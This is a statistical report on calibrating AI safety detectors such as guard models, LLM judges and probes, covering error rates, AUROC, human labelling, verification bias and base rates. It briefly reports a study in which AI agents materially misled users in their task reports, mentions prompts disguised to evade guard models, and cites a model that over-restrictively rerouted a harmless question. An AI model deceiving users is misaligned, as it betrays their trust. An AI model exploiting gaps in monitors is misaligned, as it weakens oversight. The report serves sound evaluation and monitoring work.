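# Calibrating automated safety classifiers before trusting their verdicts

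## What a detector's verdict is and how its errors are described

Automated safety detectors are programs that read a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, and label it as harmful or harmless, supported or hallucinated, biased or not. Companies use them to screen more traffic than their staff could read, and researchers use them to grade the thousands of answers that a single safety test can produce. A detector can fail to flag an item it should, or flag one it shouldn't. Much of the vocabulary for these errors comes from medical testing, including the term "positive" for the bad result. In this report, a positive item is one that is harmful, hallucinated or biased.

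### The kinds of detector and their two jobs

A guard model is a language model trained specifically to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined nine of them in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Most guard models first give a binary verdict, then name a category of harm only if the verdict is "unsafe". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models with three labels. Its text-generating models take a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation as input, and output "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The "controversial" label covers content that some applications would allow and others would not.

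An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade outputs. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge. It read full records of AI agents doing everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and judged whether the agent's report had materially misled the user. The researchers ran the judge three times on each record and combined the verdicts by consensus.

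Entailment checkers detect hallucination by scoring how well a source text supports a claim in the model's answer. A claim without support counts as hallucinated. Toxicity scorers such as Perspective were developed for online comments and return a number for how toxic a passage is. Bias scorers rate text for stereotypes or hostility towards a group, often to compare ratings between groups.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of the text itself. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Because the model computes them anyway, running a probe adds little computation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on only 450 labelled prompts. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building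 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted Gemini model does, at less than a ten-thousandth of the price.

These programs are used to decide what to do with single items, such as blocking a request or sending an answer to a human reviewer, and to count how often a model misbehaves. As an example of counting, Zhang and colleagues reported that nine models deceived the user in between 0% (Claude Opus 5) and 24.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the judged records. The same program can do both jobs. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical AI models, uses a Qwen3Guard model built for moderation to judge other models' safety.

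Errors can cancel when a classifier is used to count harmful messages, but not when it is used to filter them. A filter that blocks a nurse's question about overdoses and lets through a recipe for a bomb has failed twice. The same two errors leave the total count unchanged, so the reported rate is still correct.

### From input to verdict

Most verdicts depend on a score and a threshold. The detector flags an item if its score is at or above the threshold. In the simplest case, a probe, the score is a weighted sum. Tsatsos's version multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant. The higher the score, the more the prompt resembles the unsafe prompts in the training data. Someone then has to choose the threshold. This type of probe has a default threshold of zero, the score at which it estimates a 50% chance that the prompt is unsafe, but that default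 may not suit the data or the use.

Guard models hide this step because they print a word. The score is still there. Before printing, the model assigns a raw value *z* to every word it might print next, and Liu and colleagues recover a score from the values of the two label words:

score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

If the value for "unsafe" is larger by 1, the score is 0.73. Printing the more likely of the two words is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5.

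A prompted judge usually returns only a verdict, so the only thing to adjust is the wording of the prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their judge and saw no significant improvement. Some judges can abstain. In the *AgentDecept* experiment, the judge reached a decisive verdict on 99% of the records from Claude Opus 5 but only 87% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the published rates exclude the undecided records. If those records are more likely to be deceptive than the rest, the published rates are too low.

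### The two-by-two table

Suppose people carefully label 1,000 answers and find 100 of them harmful, and a detector then judges the same 1,000. The counts below are invented.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Detector does not flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful answers that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it doesn't flag, 855 of 900, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it does flag, 45 of 900, or 5%. Each rate is calculated from only the harmful answers or only the harmless ones, so none of them depends on how common harmful answers are.

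Precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, is calculated across the top row instead. It is 90 of 135, or 67%. Prevalence, the share of all answers that are truly harmful, is 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Precision uses counts from both columns, so it falls when harmful answers become rarer, even if the detector has not changed.

Now use the same detector to count. It flags 135 answers, so it reports a harm rate of 13.5% where the truth is 10%. In general:

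reported rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Misses lower the reported rate of harm and false alarms raise it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the net effect depends on the prevalence. The paper calls a correct answer "positive", so its sensitivity is this report's specificity and vice versa. In the terms used here, its example is a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. This judge overstates the rate of harm when the true rate is below 25% and understates it when the true rate is higher.

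The columns headed "truly" also depend on labels. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on the guard model of the same name, reviews the model's apparent false positives and judges a notable portion of the benchmark's labels debatable because the flagged prompts arguably deserved a flag. That may well be right, but rechecking only the disagreements can only improve a detector's figures, because it misses any item that the label and the detector both got wrong.

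Published comparisons of guard models often summarize the table with one number, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the example, F1 is 0.77. The 855 harmless answers that the detector correctly left unflagged do not affect it. *Exstill* (2026), which compares a new guard model with four existing ones, reports the share of harmless prompts flagged, in rows separate from F1.

F1 also depends on where one draws the line between safe and unsafe. The Qwen3Guard models have a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. For the largest model, switching from strict to loose raises F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on one set of prompts (ToxicChat) and lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another (Aegis). The Qwen3Guard report's headline average for English prompts, 90.0, uses the better mode on each of seven benchmarks, but a company running the model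 on live traffic has to choose a mode before it knows the correct labels. With either mode kept fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival model.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. When the reference is a set of human labels, people often call the same figure agreement. It hides which way a detector errs. Take another invented set of 1,000 answers, 200 of them harmful, and two detectors:

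| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 100 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 0 of 800 | 100 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Reported rate of harm | 10% | 30% |

When the two detectors are used to filter answers, detector A blocks no harmless answers but lets half of the harmful ones through, while detector B blocks every harmful answer along with 100 harmless ones. When they are used to estimate the rate of harmful answers, A gives 10% and B gives 30%, although the true rate is 20%. If one laboratory tests its model with A and another tests an identical model with B, the second model will look far more dangerous.

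Real detectors differ in the same way, though less starkly. Kramár and colleagues scored each detector by a weighted average of its error rates, in which a false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a rate of missed attacks. Two prompted models scored nearly the same, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21%. But Pro missed 16.0% of short attack prompts, compared with 8.6% for Flash, and Flash flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, compared with 6.7% for Pro. A service with many security professionals among its customers might reasonably prefer Pro, while one that mostly fears attackers would want Flash.

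### AUROC, a measure without a threshold

A detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate at a given threshold make up its operating point. Lowering the threshold never reduces either one. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is called the AUROC (some papers write AUC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every positive item outscores every negative one.

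Only the order of the scores matters. Here are five items with a threshold of 0.6, before and after adding 0.2 to every score:

| Item | Truth | Score | Verdict | Score + 0.2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.65 | flag | 0.85 | flag |
| 2 | harmful | 0.45 | pass | 0.65 | flag |
| 3 | harmless | 0.50 | pass | 0.70 | flag |
| 4 | harmless | 0.20 | pass | 0.40 | pass |
| 5 | harmless | 0.10 | pass | 0.30 | pass |

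Two harmful and three harmless items make six pairs. The harmful item scores higher in five of them, all except item 2 against item 3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, in both versions. But the verdicts differ between the versions, so sensitivity rises from one in two to two in two, and the false-positive rate rises from zero to one in three.

A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still perform poorly at the threshold where it is used. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to recognise false claims in agents' reports, taking the judge's verdicts as ground truth, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of innocent turns, the probe caught 7 of the 37 deceptive records. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Whether the probe is excellent or nearly useless depends on how many false alarms its owner can tolerate, so it can't be determined from the AUROC alone.

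The shift in the five-item table also occurred with Tsatsos's probes. Thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in a second, where scores were lower. The ranking also got worse, but by less, and the best of the four probes still had an AUROC of 0.84 on the second collection.

### Two meanings of calibration

In metrology, the science of measurement, calibration has two steps, as defined by the JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary. The first is to establish how an instrument's readings relate to known standards, and the second is to use that relation to get a measurement from a reading. For example, if a kitchen scale reads 1.05 kg with a one-kilogram weight on it, later readings can be corrected accordingly without adjusting the scale. For a detector, the standards are items whose true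 label is known, and the readings are its verdicts. The sensitivity and false-positive rate describe the relation between them and can be used to correct a raw count.

In machine learning, "calibrated" more often describes scores. A score is calibrated if it behaves as a probability, so that about 80% of all items scored 0.8 are truly positive. Adjusting scores towards this, for which methods exist, is a separate task from measuring error rates.

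Two recent papers use "calibrating" in different senses. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) use it roughly as a metrologist would. They run a judge on 32 conversations that already have human scores, then shift and stretch its scores to match the human ones. This keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot make a judge better at telling good conversations from bad. When judges had to say which of two calls a voice agent had handled more successfully, none beat the rule "pick the shorter call", which was right 65% of the time; human raters agreed with each other 84% of the time. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) use it to mean making a judge's stated confidence match how often it is right. They found that judges with and without special training were about equally well calibrated, although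 their accuracy differed.

A detector can be well calibrated but fail to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, or the reverse. If 10% of answers are harmful, a detector that gives every answer a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold flags either all of them or none. The opposite failure is familiar in medicine. The article *Calibration* points out that a model can separate patients well and still overestimate the risk for all of them.

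Liu and colleagues tested guard models on prompts disguised to slip past safety measures. WildGuard had the best F1, 92.8%, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 34.9 percentage points on average. This matters little to a company that only blocks whatever WildGuard labels harmful, though one that uses the stated confidence to decide which cases go to a human reviewer could easily send the wrong ones.

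## Measuring a detector's error rates against human labels

To fill in a two-by-two table, someone has to decide which items are truly harmful. For AI outputs, that usually means asking people to label a sample and comparing their labels with the detector's verdicts. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes happen earlier, when someone writes the labelling instructions, picks the items or shows the labellers too much information.

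### Writing the rubric

Without a written definition of harm, each labeller will apply their own. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests for testing AI models, includes a definition that took several months to write. To count as harmful, an answer must carry out the harmful behaviour, not just discuss it, and it can still count if it adds a warning. Code with errors also counts if it is a clear attempt. The researchers often added or refined a rule when they found an answer that the earlier version didn't cover. They also put the rules into their classifier's prompts so that it would apply the same definition as the human labellers.

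A short trial round shows where a definition is unclear. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters tried out a set of checks for mental-health chatbots. All their pilot disagreements on one check came from two questions of definition. A clinician later settled both in writing, which a third rater's vote would not have done.

### Drawing the sample and labelling it blind

The sample should come from the traffic the detector will judge. A random sample is simplest, but if 2% of answers are harmful, 1,000 random answers will include only about 20 harmful ones, and any estimate of sensitivity depends on those 20.

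One solution is to sample more heavily where harm is likely and then correct for the imbalance with weights. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a platform that is more likely to select items with high risk scores from existing safety models. It weights each sampled item by one divided by its chance of selection, so an item with a 1-in-50 chance counts as 50 items. The platform never uses the risk score as a label. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a similar method on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in records of talks with firms. It compared 1,000 simulated random samples with 1,000 simulated samples that took 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. Sampling by score band cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

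Labellers should not see the detector's verdict. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Those who saw tags suggested by a language model worked no faster than the others, but they often adopted the suggestions. When the researchers graded the model against the resulting labels, its measured performance went up. Tagging themes isn't a safety task, but deciding whether an answer is harmful calls for the same kind of judgement and probably leaves people just as open to suggestion.

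In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, two expert labellers rated outputs without knowing which model had produced them, how the automated scorer had rated them, or what the other expert thought. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on adolescents' mental-health conversations, clinicians recorded their own ratings, and the messages they had relied on, before seeing the automated result. They then said whether they agreed with it.

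### Resolving disagreements

When three labellers disagree, the majority can decide, but two labellers need another way to settle their differences. The phone-agent study used a third person, and calculated agreement from the original labels before that person resolved any differences. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, the more experienced of the two raters decided. The researchers also recalculated every conclusion with the other rater's labels to see whether it depended on whose labels they used.

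Rechecking only the items where people and the detector disagree can inflate the measured agreement. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), an annotator labelled 98 model outputs and disagreed with the classifier on 13. A second look at those 13 reversed 10 labels, all in the classifier's favour, which raised agreement from 86.7% to 96.9% and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, from 0.713 to 0.936. The paper rejects the higher figure as evidence of reliability because it reflects the choice of items to recheck. A fairer recheck would also include a random sample of the items on which they agreed.

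### Four judges on the same 596 answers

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao took the majority label as correct. One judge was the classifier that the HarmBench team trained for this task. The other three were small, open general-purpose models, which Gao prompted to judge whether each answer complied with the harmful request.

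Gao published precision and recall for each judge and, for the prompted models, the number of harmful answers they caught. These figures imply that 270 answers were harmful and 326 harmless, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| Judge | Precision | Recall (sensitivity) | Harmful answers flagged, of 270 | Harmless answers flagged, of 326 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 263 | 52 | 0.84 |
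| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 175 | 41 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 47 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 16 | 2 | 0.99 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 7 harmful answers and correctly passed 274 harmless ones. According to the human labels, 45% of the answers were harmful. The estimate would be 53% using the HarmBench classifier, 36% using Phi, and 8% and 3% using the two Qwen models.

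Gao concludes that the classifier flags too much, while the prompted models have high precision but miss a lot. The description of the prompted models fits the Qwen models better than Phi, which raised almost as many false alarms as the classifier and had the lowest precision of the four.

The study can't show that prompted judges in general miss most harm, because it covers one dataset and all three prompted models are small and well behind the best available. Gao didn't tune the models' prompt, which contained a single question, whereas the human labelers had followed HarmBench's longer list of rules. *HarmBench* reports that a GPT-4 judge agreed with its human labels 88% of the time, far more often than either Qwen model did in Gao's test.

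The classifier also had an advantage, because error rates tend to be too low when measured on items that guided a detector's development. The HarmBench team adjusted GPT-4's prompts until they did well on this labelled set, then trained the classifier to imitate GPT-4 over 15 rounds, during which they checked its accuracy on the same set. Even so, Gao's counts include 59 errors, while the HarmBench team reported 41. Gao ran a compressed version of the classifier, but compression changed only 1.3% of its verdicts, or about eight, so most of the gap has some other cause, perhaps the way each team combined the three human labels.

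### Putting intervals on the rates

Another sample of answers would have given somewhat different rates. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the measured rate might be, and sensitivity and specificity each need their own. A good general choice is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of items behind it, the interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

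with z = 1.96. For sensitivity, *n* counts only the harmful items, and for specificity only the harmless ones. The HarmBench classifier's sensitivity of 97.4% has an interval from 94.7% to 98.7%, and its specificity of 84.0% has one from 79.7% to 87.6%.

A large sample can still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity if it contains few harmful answers. Suppose a detector catches 18 of the 20 harmful answers in a sample of 1,000 and correctly passes 931 of the 980 harmless ones. Its specificity is 95%, with a confidence interval from 93% to 96%. Its sensitivity is 90%, but the interval runs from 70% to 97%.

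The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is a slightly more cautious alternative. Its lower limit is the error rate at which a sample would contain at least as many errors as observed only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the rate at which a sample would contain that many errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 5 errors in 40 items, the exact interval runs from 4% to 27%, and the Wilson interval from 5% to 26%. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is a poor choice here because it gives a zero-width interval when a detector makes no errors.

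If a detector makes no errors on *n* items, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. A detector with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of making no errors on *n* items, and this chance falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. A detector that caught all of 100 harmful answers may therefore still miss 3% of harmful answers in general. To support a claim that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch about 300 out of 300.

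All of these formulas treat the items as independent. Ten answers to the same prompt provide less information than answers to ten different prompts, so the intervals are too narrow when a sample contains many near-repeats. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* accounts for this in its agreement figures by repeatedly resampling whole cases instead of single labels.

### When people check only the flagged items

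Companies often label only the items that their detector flags, because those go to a reviewer anyway. These labels are enough to estimate precision but not sensitivity, because nobody has looked for the harmful items that the detector missed. Medical researchers call this practice partial verification, and they call the resulting error verification bias.

Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of 100,000 requests, and reviewers find that 1,200 of the 2,000 are harmful. Precision is 60%, but labels on the flagged requests alone don't determine sensitivity, which is 100% if the other 98,000 requests are all harmless and 10% if 10,800 of them are harmful.

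The remedy is to also label a random sample of the unflagged requests and weight each one by one over its chance of selection. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged requests and find 4 harmful, each of the 4 stands for 98 requests. The detector has missed an estimated 392 harmful requests and caught 1,200, so its estimated sensitivity is 1,200 / (1,200 + 392), or 75%. Begg and Greenes proposed this correction for medical tests in 1983.

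The 75% sensitivity estimate is based on only four requests. The exact confidence interval for 4 in 1,000 is 0.11% to 1.02%, so the detector may have missed between about 107 and 1,000 harmful requests. Its sensitivity could therefore be as low as 55% or as high as 92%.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a medical example with invented numbers. Of 500 people who have a scan, 100 have an abnormal result. Doctors biopsy 75 of those and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the people biopsied, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. Scaled up to everyone scanned, the 5 missed cases become 50 and the 50 detected cases become about 67, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%.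 Corrected sensitivity is unstable when the biopsies find few missed cases. With two instead of five it would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%.

Labelling more of the unflagged items that scored just below the threshold helps, because misses are most likely there. Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example read 500 of the 8,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests and 500 of the other 90,000. They find 20 harmful requests in the first group, which scales up to about 320 across the 8,000, and none in the second, so the estimated sensitivity is 79%. But by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the second group could be harmful. That would add 540 missed requests and lower sensitivity to 58%.

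*PinSieve* (2026) uses such weights to estimate a content-triage system's miss rate on live traffic. It also caps extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

The simple correction assumes that an item's chance of being checked depends only on the detector's verdict or score. If reviewers also read unflagged requests that users complained about and treat them as part of the random sample, they will overestimate the number of misses. People often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* mentions a review of 145 medical studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias.

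The HarmBench set has a related weakness. HarmBench chose answers for labelling by its classifier's verdict, pairing flagged answers with unflagged ones, so about half of the set is flagged. Choosing answers by verdict changes the measured sensitivity and specificity, whereas choosing them by true label would not. In Gao's counts, 83.5% of the flagged answers and 2.5% of the unflagged ones (7 of 281) are harmful. If the same percentages held in a larger collection where the classifier flagged only 10% of the answers, its sensitivity would be 79% instead of 97%, and its specificity 98% instead of 84%.

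### When the human labels are wrong

So far, the human label has counted as the truth. Suppose instead that 3% of the items labelled "clean" are really harmful. A perfect detector would flag them, each flag would count as a false alarm, and its measured specificity would be 97%. In general, if *e* is the share of "clean" items that are really harmful:

measured specificity = (1 − e) × specificity + e × (1 − sensitivity)

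Suppose a detector has a true specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 90%. If *e* is 3%, its measured specificity is 96.3%, so it appears to flag 3.7% of harmless items when it really flags 1%. Raising the threshold until the measured rate fell to 1% would mean missing at least two thirds of the harmful items mislabelled as harmless. The distortion matters less for a weaker detector. With a true specificity of 84% and the same sensitivity, the measured specificity would be 82%.

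The formula assumes that the detector catches harmful items that human labellers marked as harmless as easily as it catches other harmful items, which may be too generous. Both the labellers and the detector can miss well-hidden harm, and each item they both miss counts as a correct verdict, which makes the detector look better than it is.

Developers who review their own model's apparent errors tend to conclude that the labels are at fault. *GLiGuard* found doubtful labels on prompts marked safe, which would make the measured specificity too low. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a company's report on its own guard model, attributes most of the model's apparent misses to prompts wrongly marked harmful, which would make the measured sensitivity too low.

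Mixing in items with a known answer is a less one-sided way to measure how often labellers err. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator looked for wrong labels in image collections used to test vision models. On the control images, the annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If that annotator rejects 20% of the labels in a collection, the true share of wrong labels is about 0.20/0.71, or 28%. The same method would work for harm labels, but control items with an undisputed answer are probably easier than the rest, so they may make labellers look more reliable than they are.

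### When people disagree about what is harmful

Control items need a right answer, and experts don't always agree that there is one. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained for 90 minutes and then rated 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves, was between 0.09 and 0.30 on every scale. It may have been low partly because the responses were alike, since the typical disagreement was only about half a point. But some disagreements were clearly about principle. On whether the chatbot had been open about its limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI. Another was satisfied if the chatbot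 suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much better agreement. Their clinicians filled in a 30-item form about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five aspects of safety. They were unanimous on 75% of the ratings and split two to one on almost all of the rest. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between an LLM judge and their consensus. The form probably explains much of this agreement, but all of the clinicians also worked for the company that ran the study, and colleagues may share habits that outsiders don't. A form could also settle the psychiatrists' dispute about how to label AI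 reminders, by stating whether a reminder is required, but they might still disagree about what is safe.

Raters can also disagree because they misunderstand the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had said, although they were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy did not clearly cover. The researchers also found differences between age groups and education levels, which rewording the policy is unlikely to remove.

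Models' responses seem harder to label than requests. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people per item judged whether it broke a written safety rule. Individual judgements matched the dataset's labels, which a language model had generated, 88.1% of the time for simple requests but 72.6% for models' responses.

Such disagreement limits how well any detector can score. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), clinicians' ratings of concerning chatbot behaviour correlated at 0.41 with each other and 0.49 with those of an LLM judge. The paper concludes from this that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. If the clinicians' errors are independent and about equally large, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only √0.41, or 0.64, with a single clinician. The judge's 0.49 therefore corresponds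 to a correlation of about 0.77 with the clinicians' shared view. Using more clinicians per item would raise the limit, but only to the extent that their differences are random; averaging the psychiatrists' scores, for example, would have produced a standard that none of them held.

Forcing labellers to choose between "yes" and "no" can hide the fact that both answers are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that people and an LLM judge may choose differently in such cases, and suggest letting labellers mark every answer they consider reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. A simpler precaution is to report a detector's error rates both for all items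 and for those on which the labellers were unanimous. The unanimous items will be easier, so their error rates can't replace the overall rates, but a large gap between the two suggests that many of the detector's "errors" are on items that people disagree about too.

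## What an alarm means when harm is rare

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a classifier performs on items whose labels are known. A reviewer looking at a live alarm doesn't know the label and has to judge how likely the alarm is to be right, which also depends on how common harm is. In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier had a sensitivity of about 0.97 and a specificity of about 0.84. Most of its alarms were right, partly because almost half of the answers it judged were harmful. On ordinary traffic, where harm is rare, nearly all of its alarms could be wrong.

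### From error rates to precision

Suppose this classifier checks 100,000 items and its error rates stay the same whatever the mix.

| Prevalence | Harmful items | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45,000 | 43,650 | 8,800 | 83% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,850 | 15,200 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 97 | 15,984 | 0.6% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier still catches 97 of the 100 harmful items, but a reviewer would have to read about 166 alarms to find each one.

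The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given harm into the probability of harm given a flag:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The top line is the share of all items that are both harmful and flagged, and the bottom line is the detector's reported rate.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 0.97/0.16, or about 6. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to about 6:999. A flagged item is therefore about six times as likely to be harmful as an average one, but it is still almost certainly harmless.

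If a detector catches 97 of the 100 harmful items in a set of 100,000, it can raise at most 97 false alarms on the 99,900 harmless items for at least half of its alarms to be real. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.097%. The HarmBench classifier's rate is 165 times higher. By the rule of three, confirming a rate as low as 0.097% would require the detector to check about 3,100 harmless items without a false alarm, and the HarmBench set has only 326.

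A precision figure from one mix therefore doesn't apply to another. Gao suggests correcting a reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful, the HarmBench classifier would report 20%. Multiplying by its measured precision of 0.835 gives 17%, more than three times the true rate. For the same reason, a detector fitted to a balanced set gives too high a probability of harm where harm is rare.

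### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbot developers did. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day. He assumed that each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so he divided the day's log into 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions.

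Suppose a system logs about 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions. A detector that catches both and flags 1 in 100,000 harmless events raises about one false alarm a day, so two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that a detector's false-alarm rate limits its usefulness far more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

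At 0.1% prevalence, raising the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity to 100% would increase its precision only from 0.60% to 0.62%, whereas halving its false-positive rate would double its precision.

Axelsson's claim about how people respond to false alarms has weaker support than his arithmetic. He expected security officers to lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false, but he found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He also acknowledged that he had assumed the frequency of intrusions. When he compared published tests with his target false-alarm rate, several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close.

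An unflagged item, by contrast, is almost always harmless when harm is rare. At 0.1% prevalence, the HarmBench classifier passes 83,919 items, of which 3 are harmful. This is weak evidence of the classifier's quality, because a detector that flagged nothing would also be right about 99.9% of the items it passed.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbot traffic, but the consequences differ. Axelsson's alarms all go to one officer, who probably has other duties. A chatbot company can respond to every alarm automatically, so nobody learns to ignore them, and false alarms affect users instead. When a journalist asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a switch to a weaker model (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, 2026). Such a switch is annoying, but less so than a refusal.

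Axelsson also assumed that each attack affects a single event, which gives the detector one chance to catch it. He conceded that this assumption fits poorly when an intruder poses as a legitimate user for a long time. It probably also fits poorly for many people who misuse chatbots, since they may send dozens of messages. Several weak alarms from one account can add up to good evidence.

### Sending alarms to a second check

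An alarm with low precision can be worth having if responding to it takes few resources. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes a policy on how long to wait before acting. AI companies more often pass the flagged items to a slower, more accurate detector or to a person.

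In the earlier example of the HarmBench classifier at 0.1% prevalence, a second detector could screen only the items the classifier flags. Suppose this detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 97 | 15,984 | 0.6% |
| Flagged by both | 87 | 160 | 35% |

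Precision rises from 0.6% to 35%, and the number of missed harmful items rises from 3 to 13.

This calculation assumes that the two detectors err independently, so the second detector's error rates on harmful and harmless items are the same whether or not the classifier has flagged them. The assumption fails if both react to the same misleading features, such as the name of a poison in a question about a crime novel. The second detector would flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless items if it saw them all. In the worst case, the classifier flags all 999 too, and precision is only 8%. The second detector would do about as well alone, so the classifier saves computation but removes none of the second detector's false alarms. Shared errors on harmful items are less of a problem. If the second detector's misses include the 3 items that the classifier missed, the pair catches 90 harmful items instead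 of 87.

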